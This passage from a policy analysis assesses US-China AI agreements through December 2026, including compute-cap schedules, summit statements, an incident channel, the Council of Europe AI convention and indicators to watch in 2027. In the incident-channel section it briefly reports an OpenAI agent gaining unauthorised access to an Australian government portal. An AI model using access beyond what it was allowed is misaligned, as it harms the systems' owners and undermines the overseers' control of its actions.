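The arithmetic also affects how drafters write the cap. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, one would have governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while Heim and Koessler recommend revising it every couple of months. At the sixfold rate, a cap should fall by about a quarter every two months. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either government could therefore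 let the cap loosen by withholding its approval. An automatic schedule like the Montreal Protocol's would prevent this if both governments had to agree to pause it.

A schedule is useless without a record of where the chips are, and delay damages that record most. Governments can negotiate a limit later and correct it if they choose badly, but they cannot easily reconstruct who bought several million chips over years when nobody tracked the sales. Even a first agreement confined to terrorists' use of AI could require its members to keep AI chip sales records that inspectors could use later, without committing anyone to a cap.

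## Judging the AI agreements reached by December 2026

None of the AI agreements that the United States and China had announced by early December 2026 requires either government to record chip sales, limit a training run or stop anything it was already doing. The two countries' leaders did meet in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen during 2026, and officials announced something about AI around each meeting.

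### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

| Date | Commitment | Form | In both governments' accounts? | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement by the two presidents | Yes | None |
| May 2026 | The governments hold talks on AI, which Bessent said would help keep advanced models from non-state actors | Remarks by officials | The talks are, but the purpose comes from Bessent | None |
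| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Matching lists of summit results | Yes | Each side sees what the other sends, but not what it leaves out |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account in a television interview | No | None |

All four are political statements, so none creates a legal duty.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and their teams held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. The round went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution in Washington, that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The discussion turned to politics and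 trade.

Six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government already thought this wise for its own reasons, and that neither made its policy depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. The statement therefore had almost no depth by the measure Downs and his colleagues use. It also covers only the final decision, so either country may use AI to detect missiles, select targets or advise the person who decides.

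After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" of best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. He seems to have meant a set of procedures, not a treaty. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". Bessent's protocol came closer than anything else the two governments have discussed to a first agreement on a use with no legitimate purpose, because both fear terrorists with advanced models. By September it was no longer on the official lists. Xi told Trump that they could guard against "misuse or malicious use of AI" together, but neither government has promised to do so in its published wording on AI.

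*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' September texts. They match closely, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists AI seventh of the eight. It adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

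### The incident channel

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline let leaders reassure each other in a crisis, so a leader who wanted to prevent a war had good reason to use it. The AI channel is harder to use because a government would often have to admit that one of its own companies had lost control of a model, and its rival might have no other way of finding out.

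Neither government has explained which incidents call for a message, or what the message must contain. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they also haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. American officials might consider that a matter for OpenAI and Australia, while Chinese officials might want to be told at once. Unless the two governments agree in advance whether such incidents must be reported, each can stay silent and still say that it has kept the agreement.

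The channel could become more useful than any of the statements about human control, because a limit on AI development would also need incident reports. For the channel to carry such reports, officials would have to agree on categories of incident, a deadline for reporting and a right to ask follow-up questions. They could send a few test messages to check that the right people receive them.

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Both governments had scheduled the next round for November, but by 5 December neither appeared to have announced that it had taken place.

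### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing the Shenzhen understanding in more than one way. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first of these rules covers a single drone strike. Under the last, an officer could approve an offensive in the morning and leave the drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day. The United States could accept the last rule without changing much, since a 2012 Pentagon directive already required commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

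China's published accounts mention neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government carries on its website, reports that Xi urged both countries in general terms to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's fuller account in Chinese says Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, and it does not mention armed forces either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

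China may well have agreed to the Shenzhen understanding, since short official summaries leave out a lot. But the two governments' accounts also differed after the Beijing summit in May. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the White House claimed that both leaders had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, and Chinese statements did not affirm it. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the result of that summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". Until Beijing confirms the Shenzhen understanding, it is safer to treat it as the US account of what was discussed.

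The United States also did little to build on it elsewhere. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, American objections helped weaken the mandate for talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

### Has one step led to the next?

Between 2024 and 2026 the agreements widened on paper from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, and the two states with the most to lose took part throughout. But a wider promise becomes a stricter limit only when it makes a capable state give something up, and neither government has named a weapon, plan or model that it will change.

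The 2026 steps are clearly connected. In May, officials agreed to hold talks, and in September both governments formally established the dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams also discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the Washington summit.

There is much less evidence that the 2024 statement caused any of this. The dialogue had lapsed, and MacCarthy and Schonander trace the push to restart it to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had found that its new model, Claude Mythos, could discover unknown flaws in software, and decided not to release it publicly. No Chinese institution was among the organisations allowed to use Mythos to strengthen their defences, so Beijing had a new reason to want talks. Public alarm grew again before the September summit, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned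 from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. These events explain the timing at least as well as the 2024 statement, which was made under a different American president.

### Preparations for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump expects Xi to attend.

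AsiaOne expects the leaders to also discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports and the future of their trade truce, which the two governments extended in September by only two months. The summit's formal agenda gives AI safety little prominence. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists the technology theme as "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone". Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was cutting back the wider G20 agenda.

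In Shenzhen the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call "strategic stability", and officials could include AI in it. If they jointly published even one sentence on military decisions, that would settle whether China accepts Bessent's account. Whether the sentence covered "any" decisions or only "major" ones would show how much the two governments were committing to.

### The UN vote on nuclear command

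In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. A large majority supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against.

The United States is unlikely to have objected to the basic principle. In 2022 it had promised, with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, and it had made a similar statement with China a year before the vote. But the resolution covered more than the decision to launch. Command systems also gather warnings, present options and pass on orders, and armed forces want AI for some of that work. Nuclear powers also tend to resist advice about their arsenals from states that have none, which was probably part of the reason for the US objection.

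The United States and Russia opposed a General Assembly resolution that could not have bound them, since resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Their opposition is a serious concern for anyone who hopes to turn the 2024 statement into a treaty. A ban on AI making the final decision is easy to accept, but the same governments object once a text covers the systems that shape that decision. Those systems may matter more in practice than the ban itself.

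### The child safety pledge

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva in July 2026. Hardly any government would oppose its purpose, and a pledge takes effect as soon as someone makes it, without the years of ratification that have delayed the UN cybercrime convention.

A pledge on child safety adds something if the companies that make general image models join it and accept duties that outsiders can observe. For example, they could promise to test before release whether each model can produce CSAM, and to publish how often it failed. Governments could then write those duties into law, as the European Union has partly done. If signatories only condemn abuse, the pledge repeats earlier statements. Either kind of pledge would do little to advance a cap on training.

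### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the most formal of the wider agreements. It opened for signature in September 2024 as the first international treaty on AI meant to bind its members, and the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel signed on the first day. Members must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, keep records and offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated.

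Its drafters removed most of what would have affected a race between powerful states:

- National defence lies outside the convention altogether.
- Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
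- For private companies, each member may apply the convention's duties or choose "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose.

A developer could therefore train a much more capable model under a defence contract without the convention applying. A commercial developer would have duties mainly once it tested the model in ways that affect people or made it available, and its government could decide what form those duties took. The United States had pressed for flexibility on private companies during the negotiations, and the compromise helped keep the country in the treaty.

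Members must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that assesses the need and finds none has complied fully. The clause doesn't name any specific use, not even producing child abuse images, and members may reach different conclusions about the same system. The clause resembles the 1963 test ban treaty's promise to continue negotiating, except that each government deliberates alone.

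The convention comes into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Like the ozone treaties, it doesn't depend on any one country, so it can take effect without the United States, which signed under Biden but has not ratified. China took no part in the drafting and could join only by invitation.

Within two years of joining the treaty, members report on what they have done, and they meet in a conference where they can discuss problems and propose changes, including stricter rules. But an amendment needs the acceptance of every member, which makes the treaty far harder to tighten than the Montreal Protocol. A separate protocol for willing members, like the one on racist propaganda under the cybercrime convention, would be more practical. It might prohibit a few named uses and remove members' choice over how to treat private companies. It still could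 not limit military projects, because the treaty exempts defence.

### Why some analysts see progress

Optimists put most weight on the institutions that the US and Chinese governments have started to build. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by DigiChina at Stanford University, includes the view that this was one of the May summit's most important and least noticed results. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, made a similar point about the September summit, telling the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (Wu, 2026). Fudan University (2026) also considers the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, despite intensifying competition.

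MacCarthy and Schonander welcome the dialogue but do not want the two governments to use it to negotiate limits. They recommend regular exchanges between technical experts about a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems in critical infrastructure. Each government would describe how it tests models and reduces those risks, then decide for itself what to do. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, because neither government's actions would depend on the other's. The two sides might discuss red lines or limits on releases later, after they had built some trust. For now, MacCarthy and Schonander write, the governments should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms".

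They would keep chip controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China's open models out of the talks. China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and the United States encourages open models too. The failure in Geneva somewhat supports this caution, although one bad meeting is limited evidence.

Nobody gains by breaking a promise to do what already suits them, so talks on parallel action could survive a good deal of distrust. But each government would limit training only if the other did, and these talks would give them no practice at making or checking such a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander would include discussion of making open models more secure. But without pressure to restrict those models, the talks are unlikely to produce common rules on which weights companies may publish, and a ban on AI help with weapons would need such rules.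 Experts could still use the talks to agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, a measurement negotiators would need later.

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, an industry analyst who thinks the dialogue could define red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models. They think this is more than anyone can expect from the next round.

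### Why others see statements that cost nothing

The sceptics can point to what both governments did in the same weeks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. In the interview where he announced the understanding on military decisions, Bessent also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

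Trump became less open to AI guardrails during the year. In May he said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to ORF Middle East, a research organisation. By September he was reluctant to add any, and had called fears about AI's threat to humanity a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese state-backed media said American warnings were scaremongering designed to keep the United States ahead.

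ORF Middle East also quotes Bessent saying that Washington could talk to China about AI because "we are in the lead". If so, the talks depend on a lead that the United States would have to put at risk by accepting a harder limit.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith. He would keep the dialogue narrow and use export controls to put maximum pressure on China until its calculations change. But MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking agreements that would probably constrain China's development of AI and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He distrusts the first steps more than they do, but is more willing to aim for a harder limit. One risk of his plan is that Chinese leaders who see safety talks as part of a campaign to hold China back may refuse to share anything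 useful.

Bureaucracy may be as great an obstacle as bad faith. In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are often not the people with authority, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The paper lists nine American bodies that could contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury. Even talks that leaders have endorsed can stall if no working-level official can commit an agency to anything.

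The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published shortly before the September summit, also says not to "count them out". So far the sceptics are right about restraint, because nobody has accepted any. The case for optimism rests on a dialogue and a channel that the two governments have announced but barely used, and an earlier dialogue stalled after one round. None of these commitments resembles the enforced agreement that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposed for the end of 2026.

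### What to watch in 2027

| Subject | Would suggest progress | Would suggest talk without restraint |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | Technical staff meet between summits and agree on a list of risks | Officials meet only around leaders' visits, or stop after a quarrel over chips or Taiwan |
| The incident channel | The governments define an incident, set a deadline and exchange a warning | One government learns of a serious incident in the other country from the press |
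| Military decisions | China confirms the understanding, and both name decisions that a human must make | China stays silent, and the United States still opposes binding rules in Geneva |
| Help with weapons | Both governments accept the same tests, and a developer delays or restricts a model because of them | Each side describes its own tests and developers release models as before |
| The UN's forum on AI | Both governments support a common text with specific duties | Each promotes its own institution |

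The UN forum holds its second session in New York in May 2027. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China wants to build an alternative structure for governing AI. A separate Chinese institution could give the United States and China each a place to gather allies without accepting the other's terms, though it would not prevent them from cooperating.

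The row on help with weapons would be the most informative. When a release is delayed, the company loses money and its country loses some of its lead, so a delay would be the first sign that a capable state had given something up. If the delay followed from tests that American and Chinese experts had designed together, that would also be evidence that the dialogue caused it.

Further chip controls would be much weaker evidence. McGuire wants tighter controls alongside the talks, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the two subjects apart, so all three expect controls to continue whether or not the dialogue succeeds. Another friendly summit would also be weak evidence, because the leaders met often in 2026 and each meeting gave officials a reason to announce something. It would be a better sign if technical staff kept meeting when no summit was approaching.

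A serious accident could lead to an agreement in 2027 regardless of what diplomats had done beforehand. To judge whether the diplomats' work had helped, analysts would need to know whether the governments used the incident channel in the first hours after the accident, and whether negotiators started from tests and definitions the dialogue had already produced.
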